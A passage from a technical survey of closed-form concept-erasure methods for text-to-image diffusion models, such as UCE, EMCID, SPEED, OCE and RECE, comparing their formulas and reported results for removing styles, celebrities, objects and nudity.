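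Names and styles reach this point sooner because their embeddings overlap. A direction that few of them use has a small $\mu_k$ and adds little to the budget. If artists' names differed appreciably in only 50 directions, the average weight would be about 50% for 100 names and 5% for 1,000.

Lowering $\lambda$ makes the weak directions usable again, but separating nearly parallel embeddings takes large weight changes, which also disturb unlisted words. When the list is crowded, a large $\lambda$ can therefore weaken the edits, and a small one can damage the output for ordinary prompts.

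Crowding does less harm when the edits are compatible. If the editor maps every artist's name to "art", the edits reinforce one another along whatever the names have in common. The edits conflict when the names have different anchors, or when the editor wants to preserve some of the names.

### How many artists UCE can erase

Gandikota and colleagues measured the limit with a list of 1,000 artists. They erased $n$ of them, preserved the other $1000 - n$, and generated images from 30,000 MS-COCO captions.

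| Artists erased | Artists preserved | FID | CLIP score | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unedited) | not applicable | 14.49 | 31.32 | not applicable |
| 1 | 999 | 14.37 | 31.35 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 995 | 14.30 | 31.25 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 990 | 15.56 | 31.48 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 950 | 15.10 | 31.22 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 900 | 15.09 | 30.08 | 0.30 |
| 500 | 500 | 72.40 | 21.06 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 85.48 | 16.79 | 0.47 |

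FID stays near 15 up to 100 erased artists and is much higher at 500, the next entry in the table, but the images change well before FID rises. By 100 erasures, LPIPS has reached 0.30, so the same caption and seed produce a noticeably different image, although it is still good and still matches the caption fairly well. In a separate set of example images, the styles of artists on neither list began to change after about 300 erasures.

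The preserve set shrinks as the erase list grows, so the experiment doesn't separate these two possible causes of the collapse. In the last row, UCE preserves no artists, which makes it the same method as TIME.

Lu and colleagues also used UCE to erase 100 artists' styles, but preserved only 100 others. On ordinary captions, the FID was 77.72 and the CLIP score was 19.17, compared with 15.09 and 30.08 when Gandikota and colleagues preserved 900. The two groups chose different artists and may have used different settings, but the gap is so large that the size of the preserve set probably accounts for much of it. The CLIP score for the erased artists in Lu and colleagues' test was 21.31, which is weak evidence of successful removal because ordinary captions scored even lower.

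The number of erasures seems to matter too. Gandikota and colleagues erased 10 artists, varied how many they preserved, and checked 100 artists on neither list. The styles of those 100 hardly changed when 500 or more artists were preserved. But preserving 500 artists did not prevent the collapse when the editor erased 500 others. The two tests use different measures, so the comparison is only suggestive.

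The ratio between the lists' lengths may be more informative than either count. Erasing 100 and keeping 100 gave an FID of 78, and erasing 500 and keeping 500 gave 72. If $\lambda$ is negligible, multiplying every term in both sums by the same number leaves $M$ unchanged, so longer lists with the same mix of embeddings would produce roughly the same edit. Two results can't establish this rule, but they show that the collapse can happen with fewer than 768 constraints, since Lu and colleagues' lists contained only 200 names.

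Gandikota and colleagues suggest another explanation, that a model needs a critical mass of artists to keep its general ability to draw. This is unlikely, because the next method erased 1,000 artists with little effect on ordinary pictures.

### EMCID: a separate search for each concept, then a joint edit

Xiong, Wu and colleagues moved the edit from cross-attention to the text encoder in *Editing Massive Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024). Their method, EMCID, is close to MEMIT. It treats the second matrix of each MLP layer in the encoder as the memory and works in two stages.

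The first stage finds a new memory value for each concept separately. To turn "the US president" into "Joe Biden", EMCID runs the encoder on the source prompt and adds an adjustable vector $\delta$ to the MLP's output at the last token of the subject. Gradient descent changes $\delta$ to reduce two losses:

- The text loss compares the end token's embedding for the altered source prompt with the one for the destination prompt.
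- The noise loss compares the noise that the U-Net predicts under the two prompts, using noisy versions of pictures made from the destination prompt.

The search takes 200 steps and up to 92 seconds per concept on one consumer graphics card. The searches are independent, so they can run in parallel, but 1,000 of them could take about 26 hours on a single card. This makes EMCID much slower than UCE, although it still computes the final weights with a formula. With the noise loss, an editor can also supply reference photographs instead of a destination prompt. Xiong and colleagues used this to correct six ImageNet classes that the model couldn't draw properly. UCE can't do this because it uses borrowed values.

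The second stage stores all the new values together. With the edited keys in $K_1$, the desired values in $V_1^*$, and $C_0$ estimated from a large set of image captions, the new matrix is

$$W = W_0 + \alpha\,(V_1^* - W_0K_1)K_1^\top\big[(1-\alpha)\,C_0 + \alpha K_1K_1^\top\big]^{-1}.$$

At $\alpha = 0.5$, this is exactly MEMIT's update. For a single concept, changing $\alpha$ from 0.5 multiplies $s$ by $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$, so an edit that covers half the distance at $\alpha = 0.5$ covers 60% at $\alpha = 0.6$. This stage takes less than 10 seconds for 300 concepts.

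EMCID applies the formula to the first 11 of the encoder's 12 layers, one at a time from shallow to deep. The last layer is unsuitable because a change to the subject's token there cannot reach the end token, which the text loss measures. Using more layers made the edits stronger but disturbed more of the other concepts.

EMCID also has more room for edits than UCE, because a memory key in one of these MLP layers has 3,072 entries, four times as many as a text embedding, and each layer has its own keys and its own update. Xiong and colleagues report that after 30 edits, ReFACT, which edits a single encoder layer, still preserved other concepts but no longer made the edits reliably.

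The EMCID paper tested the method on ImageNet classes, redirecting up to 300 of them, each to one of the five closest available classes by CLIP text similarity, such as "timber wolf" to "tiger". An image classifier then measured how far the pictures had moved towards the new class. EMCID's success held up as the number of edits grew, while UCE, TIME and the other baselines declined quickly. The weight budget predicts trouble for UCE here, because edits that send similar names to different targets conflict.

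The clearest figures come from a task that corrected names the model misunderstood. For example, Stable Diffusion 1.4 misunderstands "snowbird" but can draw the same bird when prompted with "junco". The editing methods redirected 140 such aliases to better-known names. UCE was also given 200 ImageNet classes to preserve.

| | Unedited model | UCE | EMCID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the classifier's probability for the right class, simple prompts | not applicable | −0.03 | 0.57 |
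| The same, varied prompts | not applicable | −0.08 | 0.35 |
| Change in probability for classes not edited | not applicable | −0.75 | −0.14 |
| CLIP score on ordinary captions | 26.62 | 12.71 | 26.24 |
| FID on ordinary captions | 13.93 | 138.42 | 15.00 |

UCE broke the model with 340 listed concepts, again far fewer than 768. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to UCE's formula, which considers only text and ignores the diffusion process, but their own ablation gives that explanation little support. Across 100 edits, the text loss alone raised the destination concept's probability by 0.513, compared with 0.533 for both losses together, and other concepts were damaged almost equally. EMCID's advantage more likely comes from its choice of layers, its search for each value and the protection from a broad sample of captions, although no experiment separates their effects.

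To erase artists' styles, EMCID redirected between 1 and 1,000 names to "art" and edited only layers 7 to 10. It preserved 500 other artists slightly better than UCE when fewer than 100 names were erased, and far better when more than 500 were. FID and CLIP score on ordinary captions hardly changed even after 1,000 erasures. The evidence that the erased styles were gone is weaker, because Xiong and colleagues show example pictures rather than a score for all 1,000 artists. After they erased "Vincent van Gogh", the model could also still generate "The Starry Night" until they erased that title separately.

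EMCID could not remove nudity, which many prompts evoke without naming it, so Xiong and colleagues combined it with UCE. They used EMCID to change 50 ImageNet concepts, then used UCE to edit cross-attention and erase "nudity". The combination reduced the number of nude images by 64%, compared with 65% for UCE alone, and most of the 50 edits kept their strength.

### The largest counts of 2025 and 2026

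Most later tests of closed-form editing stop at 100 concepts, but they measure the erased and kept concepts more carefully than the early tests did. Sun and colleagues erased 10, 50 and 100 celebrities and each time tested whether 100 others were still recognizable. Their method, Orthogonal Concept Erasure (OCE), rotates each projection's output instead of adding a correction to the weights. SPEED, from Li and colleagues, confines the edit to a null space of the preserved concepts.

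| Method | Erased faces recognised, 10 / 50 / 100 | Kept faces recognised, 10 / 50 / 100 | Time for 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 2.5% / 38.9% / 58.7% | 90.9% / 88.3% / 76.8% | 2.1 s |
| MACE | 1.9% / 3.8% / 8.0% | 96.7% / 93.2% / 91.6% | 1,800 s |
| SPEED | 3.2% / 4.0% / 5.2% | 96.5% / 95.1% / 92.7% | 5.0 s |
| OCE | 0.6% / 2.7% / 3.4% | 96.9% / 95.9% / 94.4% | 4.3 s |

Every method gets worse as the list grows, and UCE declines fastest. UCE's settings probably contributed to its weakening erasure, because more names should strengthen the pull towards the anchor if the erased names share one and the preserve set stays the same. Sun and colleagues point out that SPEED's time excludes preparing its preserve set.

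Objects seem to be harder than faces. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Many, Forget Right*, erased 50 varied ImageNet objects at once from Stable Diffusion 1.5:

| Method | Erased objects recognised | CLIP score on ordinary captions |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 87.7% | 31.43 |
| UCE | 0.0% | 22.23 |
| ESD | 19.6% | 28.21 |
| MACE | 78.9% | 31.23 |
| ScaPre | 3.9% | 29.41 |

UCE's perfect erasure score is misleading because the edited model can no longer draw most things correctly. MACE preserves other images better but erases the targets poorly, possibly because its usual preserve set contains everyday captions. Deng and colleagues' method, ScaPre, took 120 seconds. It penalises directions in which many target embeddings overlap, and concentrates the change in the outputs that best distinguish targets from neutral inputs.

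The published equations don't fully explain ScaPre's result. Deng and colleagues write that the replacement targets are often zero, but when they are, the only solution to the main equation is $W = 0$, which would wipe out the projection. A later step pulls the matrix back towards the original weights, but they don't explain how to recover the original directions from a zero matrix, so the code presumably does something more.

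When concepts are similar, problems appear at much smaller counts. In another test, Deng and colleagues took five groups of similar-looking concepts, such as breeds of retriever, and in each group erased two and kept three. After UCE, the classifier recognised the ten erased concepts 2.9% of the time, but it recognised the fifteen kept concepts only 5.6% of the time, down from 86.6%. After ScaPre, the rates were 5.8% for the erased concepts and 76.3% for the kept ones. The CLIP score on ordinary captions after UCE was 28.04, so a general measure of quality would not have shown most of this damage. *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (2026) describes a related effect, where erasing many subtypes degrades the broader category they belong to. Its remedy is a trained LoRA that keeps information about the broader category in a frozen matrix.

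*Erasing Thousands of Concepts* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on the largest number of concepts, more than 2,000 from several domains, using more than one diffusion model. Its method, ETC, trains an extra module instead of solving for new weights. ETC fits a statistical distribution to each concept's embeddings, then trains the module to remove the target concepts and leave nearby embeddings alone. The module is a mixture-of-experts network, which can send different inputs through different subnetworks. It can therefore treat two similar embeddings quite differently, so the 768-direction limit of a single linear map doesn't apply. Because a separate module is easier to remove than an edit to the projection weights, Seo and colleagues add noise to the model's own text projection and train the module to compensate, so removing the module leaves a damaged model.

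## Protecting other concepts with projections

UCE minimises the sum of the erasure and preservation errors, so the best solution may damage "Monet" a little to erase "Van Gogh" more fully. Several methods published since 2025 prevent this by confining the edit to directions orthogonal to the preserved embeddings, which leaves the outputs for those embeddings unchanged.

### The null-space constraint

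Put the preserved embeddings side by side as the columns of $C_P$. The eigenvectors of $C_PC_P^\top$ with eigenvalue zero are the directions in which no preserved embedding has any component. Together they span the null space of the preserved set. With these eigenvectors as the columns of $U_0$, the matrix $P = U_0U_0^\top$ projects any vector onto that space, so $Pc_j = 0$ for every preserved $c_j$. Now multiply the weight change $\Delta$ by $P$ before adding it:

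$$(W^{\text{old}} + \Delta P)\,c_j = W^{\text{old}}c_j + \Delta\,(Pc_j) = W^{\text{old}}c_j .$$

This holds for any $\Delta$, so the editor can choose $\Delta$ purely to erase the target. For one target $c$ with anchor $c^*$, the smallest change that reaches the anchor's output exactly is

$$\Delta P = \frac{W^{\text{old}}(c^*-c)\,(Pc)^\top}{\|Pc\|^2}.$$

The vector $Pc$ is the part of the target outside the span of the preserved embeddings. The size of the weight change is proportional to $1/\|Pc\|$, which extends UCE's $1/\sin\theta$ scaling for one close neighbour to a whole preserve set. If the target is a linear combination of preserved embeddings, $Pc$ is zero and no such edit exists.

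In the two-dimensional example, with target $(1, 0)$, anchor $(0, 1)$ and preserved neighbour $(0.8, 0.6)$, the constraint gives exactly the result that UCE approached with a tiny ridge term, including the shift of the anchor to $(1.33, -0.33)$. The constraint keeps the outputs unchanged for embeddings on the list and their linear combinations. The output for any other embedding $y$ can move up to $\|Py\|/\|Pc\|$ times as far as the target's output.

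The technique was used earlier in continual learning, where researchers projected gradients onto a null space so that training on a new task would not overwrite what a model had learned from old ones. In 2024, Fang and colleagues applied the constraint to facts stored in language models with AlphaEdit. Li and colleagues built SPEED on AlphaEdit's objective.

### SPEED: deciding which concepts to protect

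Each linearly independent embedding in the preserve set removes one of the 768 dimensions from the null space. To protect other styles while erasing a painter, Li and colleagues start from the 1,734 artistic styles that Gandikota and colleagues collected. For cartoon characters, they start from 1,352 fictional characters with popular Wikipedia pages. Both lists have more than 768 entries, so they probably leave no exact null space.

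AlphaEdit uses truncation, which treats small eigenvalues as zero. SPEED also truncates, with a threshold of 0.1 when it erases a few concepts and 0.0001 for long lists of celebrities. But a preserved embedding $p$ then keeps a small component $Pp$ in the editable space. It can move up to $\|Pp\|/\|Pc\|$ times as far as the target, so even a small $Pp$ matters if the target's component $Pc$ is also small.

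SPEED therefore refines the preserve set before it computes the projector:

- **Filtering.** It solves for the edit as if no concept needed protection, using TIME's formula, and measures how far this edit would move the output for each candidate. It discards every candidate that moves less than average, since a concept that the edit hardly touches would still use up a dimension.
- **Augmentation.** It makes ten variants of each remaining embedding by adding noise along the one direction to which the projection matrix responds least, and then filters the variants in the same way. Because all the noise lies along one line, the variants add at most one dimension to the protected span.
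- **Equality constraints.** It fixes the outputs for the start token, which is identical in every prompt, and for the empty prompt, which classifier-free guidance uses at every step.

The solution still has a closed form. With the targets in $C_E$, the anchors in $C_E^*$ and the fixed embeddings in $C_I$, it is

$$\Delta P = W^{\text{old}}(C_E^*-C_E)\,C_E^\top P\,Q\,H, \qquad H = (C_EC_E^\top P + I)^{-1},$$

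$$Q = I - HC_I\,(C_I^\top PHC_I)^{-1}C_I^\top P .$$

The identity matrix inside $H$ comes from a ridge term. With one target and no equality constraints, the edit covers a fraction $\|Pc\|^2/(1+\|Pc\|^2)$ of the distance to the anchor. If the target's embedding has a norm of about 28.7, the value *GLIGEN* reports for end tokens, the edit falls to half strength only when the target lies within about two degrees of the protected span.

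Li and colleagues tested each part by erasing Van Gogh from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They measured how far pictures in the style of Picasso, Monet, Gauguin and Caravaggio changed, using the FID between pictures made before and after the edit:

| Version | CLIP score for Van Gogh | Average FID of the four other styles |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 28.75 | not applicable |
| Null space alone, as in AlphaEdit | 27.20 | 50.4 |
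| With equality constraints | 27.20 | 48.2 |
| With filtering as well | 26.68 | 38.0 |
| With random noise added | 26.30 | 32.6 |
| With directed noise instead (SPEED) | 26.29 | 29.4 |

UCE's four FIDs in the same test average 44.5, so the hard constraint alone disturbed the other styles more than UCE's soft constraint did. Filtering, which shortens the list of protected concepts, gave the largest single gain. Increasing augmentation from 10 variants per concept to 20 raised the FID again.

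SPEED edits only the value projections. Editing the keys as well gave almost the same CLIP score for Van Gogh, 26.24, but raised the average FID from 29.4 to 42.0. Editing the keys alone left the CLIP score at 27.67.

SPEED's advantage over UCE grows with the number of targets. When only Snoopy was removed, the FID for Pikachu was 16.8 with SPEED and 19.1 with UCE. When Snoopy, Mickey Mouse and SpongeBob were all removed, it was 21.4 with SPEED and 29.2 with UCE. But UCE changed Monet's style less than SPEED did when the target was Picasso, and Picasso's style less when the target was Monet.

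SPEED's CLIP scores for erased characters are higher than those of some rivals, which might suggest weak erasure. To check this, Li and colleagues asked 30 people whether the character was gone from a sample of pictures. Participants said yes in 98.5% of cases for SPEED and 98.8% for RECE, the method from *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, even though Snoopy's CLIP score was 23.5 with SPEED and 18.4 with RECE.

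The guarantee did not prevent all loss when Li and colleagues erased 100 celebrities. Recognition of the 100 other celebrities they had supplied as the preserve set still fell from 89.7% to 85.5%. Some loss is to be expected, because filtering removes some names from the protected list and a protected name's embedding still varies with the prompt.

### How strict the projector should be

The eigenvalue threshold sets the balance between erasure and preservation, and Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HOSE*, vary it by layer. Their method computes a projector from a sample of MS-COCO captions. It uses a strict threshold in the U-Net's shallow layers, which leaves a small editable space, and a loose one in the deep layers, where they found that activity was more specific to particular concepts. They erased nudity and violence together and counted NudeNet's detections on the I2P prompts:

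| Threshold | NudeNet detections | FID on ordinary captions |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 560 | 32.6 |
| Strict in every layer | 178 | 31.3 |
| Loose in every layer | 54 | 40.3 |
| Strict in shallow layers, loose in deep ones | 116 | 34.9 |

A looser threshold removes more nudity and does more damage, and the mixed setting falls between the two extremes on both measures. That is a reasonable compromise, but these figures don't show that varying the threshold by layer beats a single intermediate threshold. In the ablation meant to test this, the row for projection without layer differences has the same numbers as SPEED's row in the main results, and the row without projection has the same numbers as UCE's. The FIDs for UCE and SPEED also exactly match those that Li and colleagues published for a test that compared edited pictures with the original model's pictures. Wei and colleagues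 report an FID for the unedited model, so they must have used a different reference, and the column probably mixes two scales.

### Double projections: a safer anchor and a hard constraint

Zhang and colleagues use the null-space constraint too, and add a way to compute the anchor. The editor lists several safe concepts, whose embeddings form the columns of a matrix $S$, and the anchor is the projection of the target onto their span:

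$$c^* = S\,(S^\top S)^{+}S^\top c ,$$

where $^+$ denotes the pseudoinverse, which works even if the safe embeddings are linearly dependent. This is the point in the safe span closest to $c$, so it keeps whatever the target shares with the safe concepts and makes $c^*-c$ as short as possible. A shorter difference generally means a smaller weight change. The choice of safe concepts still matters, because a near-synonym of the target in $S$ would bring the anchor very close to the target and leave little to erase. Editors can also skip this step and name an anchor, as in UCE.

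The second projection is the null-space edit for one target derived above. Zhang and colleagues call the space a left null space because its vectors $u$ satisfy $u^\top C_P = 0$, but it is the same one SPEED uses. With several targets, the edit exactly reaches every anchor if the parts of the targets outside the protected span are linearly independent. For large preserve sets, they also suggest truncating small singular values, and prove that a preserved output then shifts by at most the size of the update times the largest discarded singular value.

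They tested the method on ten ImageNet objects and five painters, erasing one at a time. The table gives recognition of the erased concept by a classifier, or by CLIP for styles, and the loss in points on the other concepts:

| Test | Unedited model | UCE: erased / loss on others | Double projections: erased / loss on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 85.9% | 7.8% / 6.7 | 0.8% / 2.4 |
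| Styles, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 79.5% | 14.5% / 1.1 | 11.7% / 0.5 |
| Objects, FLUX | 90.6% | 23.9% / 2.2 | 1.0% / 0.6 |

The golf ball and the cassette player, the two objects UCE erases least well, distort the first row. On the other eight objects, the two methods erase almost equally well: the classifier recognised the erased class in 1.3% of images after UCE and 0.8% after double projections. Double projections still preserve other concepts better, with an average loss of 1.9 points compared with 5.0 for UCE. The constraint therefore seems to protect other concepts as intended, but much of the apparent gain in erasure comes from a few objects.

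On FLUX, where both methods edit embedding layers, UCE left the gas pump recognisable in 73% of images and the church in 63%, compared with 0% and 12% for double projections. Zhang and colleagues write in their discussion that UCE's loss on other classes on FLUX was 23.9%, but the loss is 2.2 points in their results table. The 23.9% figure is the recognition rate for the erased classes.

### CURE: subtracting a subspace

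The methods so far redirect a name to an anchor. *CURE* (Das Biswas, Roy and Roy, 2025) uses no anchor and instead removes part of the embedding space. It collects the token embeddings of the concepts to forget in a matrix $E_f$ and those of the concepts to retain in $E_r$. Singular value decomposition then splits each matrix into orthogonal directions and their strengths, for example $E_f = U_f\Sigma_fV_f^\top$.

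The plain projector $U_fU_f^\top$ treats all these directions alike, including weak ones that may reflect accidents of wording. Das Biswas and colleagues weight each direction by its strength:

$$P_f = U_f\Sigma_f^2U_f^\top, \qquad P_r = U_r\Sigma_r^2U_r^\top .$$

A further adjustment, called spectral expansion, lets the editor control how quickly a direction's weight rises with its strength. The method then combines the two operators to remove what is specific to the forget set and spare what both sets share. For "nude anime", it should remove the nudity and keep the anime.

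With plain projectors, an edit of this kind would be $W = W^{\text{old}}\big(I - P_f(I-P_r)\big)$. For an embedding $c$ in the retain subspace, $(I-P_r)c = 0$, so the output doesn't change, just as under a null-space constraint. When the directions are weighted differently, $P_r c$ no longer equals $c$, and the output is only approximately preserved. This weighting makes CURE a compromise between UCE's soft penalty and a strict projection.

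Das Biswas and colleagues report that a CURE edit takes about 2 seconds and resists adversarial prompts better than earlier methods. The main comparisons for SPEED, double projections and Orthogonal Concept Erasure don't include CURE, so it can't be ranked directly against them. *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* (2026) also combines forget and retain subspaces, but works with activations.

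### Orthogonal Concept Erasure: rotating the outputs

Sun and colleagues object to adding anything to the weights. They treat each column of a projection matrix as a neuron and ask which of its properties carry meaning. In a small experiment with the prompt "cat", they found that halving all the weights in the key and value matrices made little difference to the picture. Rotating all the columns together by a small amount changed what the model drew, and rotating each column separately ruined the image.

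The OCE paper concludes that a concept's meaning depends mainly on the neurons' directions, and that image quality depends on the angles between them. Adding $\Delta$ to a matrix changes the neurons' lengths, their directions and the angles between them. OCE instead multiplies the matrix by an orthogonal matrix $Q$, giving $W = QW^{\text{old}}$, which changes the directions but keeps the lengths and angles.

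The best $Q$ for one target minimises $\|QA - B\|^2$, where $A$ holds the current outputs for the target and the preserved concepts and $B$ holds the desired ones. This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which has had an exact solution since 1966:

$$BA^\top = U\Sigma V^\top \quad\Rightarrow\quad Q = UV^\top .$$

The experiment only weakly supports a general claim about how these models store meaning, since it uses one concept and a handful of transformations. The restriction also has a drawback that the argument omits. An orthogonal matrix preserves the dot product between any two outputs. If the output for "Monet" must stay fixed, the output for "Van Gogh" can reach the anchor only if the anchor's output has the same length as Van Gogh's and the same dot product with Monet's. In general it doesn't, so OCE has to compromise, as UCE does.

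In the two-dimensional example with $W^{\text{old}}$ as the identity, the only orthogonal matrices that keep the neighbour $(0.8, 0.6)$ in place are the identity and one reflection. The reflection sends the target to $(0.28, 0.96)$, close to the anchor but not on it. It sends the anchor to $(0.96, -0.28)$, which still has length 1, whereas the additive edit stretched the anchor to length 1.37. A rotation or reflection can therefore turn an unlisted concept's output in the wrong direction but can't lengthen it.

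For many targets, Sun and colleagues use a looser goal than matching each target to its own anchor. They turn the subspace spanned by all the targets' outputs away from directions orthogonal to the anchors' subspace. Preservation still works one vector at a time and includes the average of $cc^\top$ over a large set of captions, as in MEMIT. When they erased 100 celebrities, this goal cut recognition of the erased faces from 7.6% to 3.4% and raised recognition of the kept faces from 91.4% to 94.4%, compared with using individual anchors. However, a prompt for an erased concept may produce something between the old concept and the anchor, so the method is less suitable for replacing one specific thing with another.

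Sun and colleagues also provide the most useful shared test of these methods, on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The object columns average the first five CIFAR-10 classes, erased one at a time:

| Method | Erased object recognised | Other objects recognised | I2P prompts that gave sexual content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 98.1% | 98.7% | 52% |
| UCE | 14.0% | 98.5% | 24% |
| MACE | 8.3% | 96.9% | 21% |
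| SPEED | 21.8% | 98.5% | 20% |
| OCE | 4.6% | 98.7% | 11% |

The results behind SPEED's average range from 0.4% for the cat to 57.8% for the airplane. Heavy overlap between a target and the protected span would produce failures like the airplane, but the choice of anchor could also explain them. For nudity, the null space has almost no effect because SPEED protects only the empty prompt. The baseline figures in the last column match those Li and colleagues had already published, so they aren't an independent replication.

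With 100 celebrities, OCE's lead over SPEED was less than two percentage points on both erased and kept faces. Each group had only about 500 pictures, so chance could account for gaps of that size. SPEED's loss on kept faces was similar in the two papers, at 4.1 points in Li and colleagues' test and 4.8 in Sun and colleagues'.

Li and colleagues used different prompts from Sun and colleagues, so the style scores in their papers can't be compared directly. After UCE had erased Van Gogh, the CLIP score for his name was 28.1 in Li and colleagues' test and 21.2 in Sun and colleagues'. SPEED scored 26.3 in the first test but 21.7 in the second, where it was close to both UCE and OCE, which scored 21.1.

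### AdaVD and CARE: projecting values during generation

A projection can also act on the value vectors while the model draws, with no change to the weights. AdaVD, which Wang and colleagues presented in 2025, records the value vector $t$ that the target produces at each token position in each cross-attention layer. During generation, it removes the component along $t$ from the prompt's own value vector $v$:

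$$v' = v - \delta\,\frac{t^\top v}{t^\top t}\,t, \qquad \delta = \frac{s}{1+\exp\{-p\,(\cos(t,v)-\epsilon)\}} .$$

The gate $\delta$ is close to zero when $v$ points away from $t$ and rises to $s$ as the two align. $p$ sets how sharply the gate opens, and $\epsilon$ sets where. A weight edit is linear, so it moves a neighbouring concept in proportion to its overlap with the target, while the gate can leave a moderately similar neighbour almost unchanged. But a user who has the code can remove the added step, as they could an output filter.

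The vector for Snoopy also contains features that other cartoon characters share, and AdaVD removes these along with the rest. Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, address this with a method called CARE. They record the values of a few concepts to keep, six by default, as the rows of a matrix $B$ with $m$ rows, and replace $t$ in the subtraction with

$$d = \Big(\frac{1}{m}B^\top B + \gamma I\Big)^{-1}t .$$

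The inverse shrinks the components of $t$ that the kept concepts use heavily. For large $\gamma$, $d$ points along $t$ and CARE becomes AdaVD. As $\gamma$ approaches zero, $d$ approaches the part of $t$ orthogonal to all the kept values. In this limit, the edit leaves any value in their span unchanged, which is the earlier null-space constraint applied to the output side of $W_v$.

Upman and colleagues compared the two on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with lower numbers better throughout:

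| Erased concept | Its CLIP score: unedited / AdaVD / CARE | Concept to keep | Its FID: AdaVD / CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snoopy | 28.5 / 20.3 / 19.4 | Mickey Mouse | 5.7 / 4.4 |
| Van Gogh | 29.2 / 24.9 / 23.6 | Picasso | 6.8 / 5.9 |
| Bruce Lee | 30.8 / 20.7 / 18.4 | Tom Cruise | 13.1 / 5.9 |

These FIDs are far below SPEED's 23.4 for Mickey Mouse after the removal of Snoopy. The papers used different numbers of generation steps, but three training-based methods got fairly similar scores in both, such as 37 and 38 for Concept Ablation. So most of the gap is probably real, and the gate is the most likely reason. CARE's results were less even when several targets were erased at once. When Upman and colleagues erased Snoopy and Mickey Mouse together, Mickey's CLIP score was 22.6 with CARE and 19.9 with AdaVD.

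Some numbers in the appendix cast doubt on the Snoopy result. After CARE erased Snoopy, the CLIP score for SpongeBob, a character it was supposed to keep, fell from 27.3 to 22.7, while AdaVD left it at 27.3. Such a large drop means the pictures match the name much less well, yet the FID of 7.4 suggests that they hardly changed. It's difficult to see how both numbers could come from the same pictures.

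In Upman and colleagues' ablation, erasure seems to start working abruptly between $\gamma = 0.1$ and $0.2$ and then change little, although they present $\gamma$ as a continuous control over the balance between erasure and preservation. For Bruce Lee, the CLIP score was 30.0 at $\gamma = 0.1$, so the erasure had barely worked. The score was 17.2 at 0.2 and 17.7 at 1.0. Between 0.2 and 1.0, the FID for Tom Cruise rose from 6.5 to 10.1, so $\gamma$ does adjust preservation once the erasure works.

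The choice of concepts to keep matters as much here as it does for weight edits. Erasure was weaker when the kept concepts were closely related to the target, Bruce Lee. His CLIP score rose from 17.2 to 22.9 because the protected directions then included much of what identifies him. The FID for Tom Cruise, who was not being erased, also worsened from 6.5 to 10.0.

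## Covering more of the target than its name

The projection methods are designed to preserve concepts outside the target, but most still specify the target by a name or a few short phrases. People can refer to the same thing in many other ways. A closed-form edit shifts any other embedding only to the extent that it overlaps with the embeddings supplied for the edit, so a description that shares little with the name can be left almost unchanged.

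*EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 206 concepts that includes prompts without the concept's name, such as one describing a loyal companion with a wagging tail that is eager for a walk. Most of the five erasure methods tested suppressed a concept noticeably less well when the prompt described it instead of naming it. Most also damaged visually similar concepts more than random ones. These findings show the familiar conflict between generality and specificity. All five methods needed at least 30 seconds per concept, far longer than UCE, so the problem isn't limited to closed-form edits.

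### RECE: erasing whatever still works

Gong, Chen and colleagues introduced RECE in 2024 in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. It starts with an ordinary UCE edit that redirects "nudity", for example, to the empty prompt. It then looks for an embedding $c'$ that makes the edited matrices produce what the original matrices produced for the word's own embedding $c$:

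$$\min_{c'}\ \sum_i \|W_i^{\text{new}}c' - W_i^{\text{old}}c\|^2 + \lambda\|c'\|^2 ,$$

where $i$ runs over all the key and value projections. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$c' = \Big(\lambda I + \sum_i W_i^{\text{new}\top}W_i^{\text{new}}\Big)^{-1}\Big(\sum_i W_i^{\text{new}\top}W_i^{\text{old}}\Big)\,c .$$

RECE redirects $c'$ to the empty prompt as well, computes another $c'$ for the resulting model, and repeats.

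In the two-dimensional example for TIME, the edit sent $(1, 0)$ 91% of the way to $(0, 1)$. If the original matrix is the identity and RECE's $\lambda$ is zero, the embedding that recovers the target's old output is $(11, -10)$, about 15 times as long as the target. Setting $\lambda = 0.01$ penalizes length, so the embedding shrinks to $(3.4, -3.1)$ and recovers only about 31% of the old output.

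Gong and colleagues added the penalty because erasing the unpenalised $c'$ made the model worse at drawing unrelated things. They prove that erasing $c' = 0$ changes nothing, but this doesn't show that a shorter $c'$ always does less harm. More convincingly, they found that as $\lambda$ rose towards 1, ordinary pictures stayed closer to the original model's and tended to match their captions better, while the number of exposed body parts didn't rise consistently.

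In RECE's five-round test on nudity, the embeddings from the first three rounds still produced nude pictures, but those from the last two didn't. Erasing those last two would damage the model for no benefit, so RECE uses three rounds for nudity. It uses one for an artist's style.

| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Unedited model | UCE | RECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed body parts, I2P prompts | 646 | 186 | 66 |
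| FID from the original model's pictures, ordinary captions | not applicable | 1.82 | 2.82 |
| CLIP score, ordinary captions | 31.33 | 31.26 | 30.95 |
| LPIPS, Van Gogh's style after its erasure | not applicable | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| LPIPS, other artists' styles after the same edit | not applicable | 0.05 | 0.08 |

The first three rows come from the nudity edit and the last two from the Van Gogh edit. Because many I2P prompts never name nudity, the large drop in body parts suggests that the derived embeddings cover phrases that the embedding of "nudity" missed. The effect on other concepts was small. Other artists' pictures changed more than under UCE, but much less than the 0.26 that Gong and colleagues measured for the fine-tuning method ESD-x. The edit took 3.4 seconds, compared with 1.2 for UCE.

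RECE's coverage still depends on what the model associates with the original word. In 60 images the unedited model generated for the prompt "nudity", NudeNet found 89 exposed female body parts and one male. The derived embeddings have the same bias toward female bodies. On the I2P prompts, RECE cut the female count from 204 to 8, but the male count only from 56 to 10.

### PURE: recording what the layers put out

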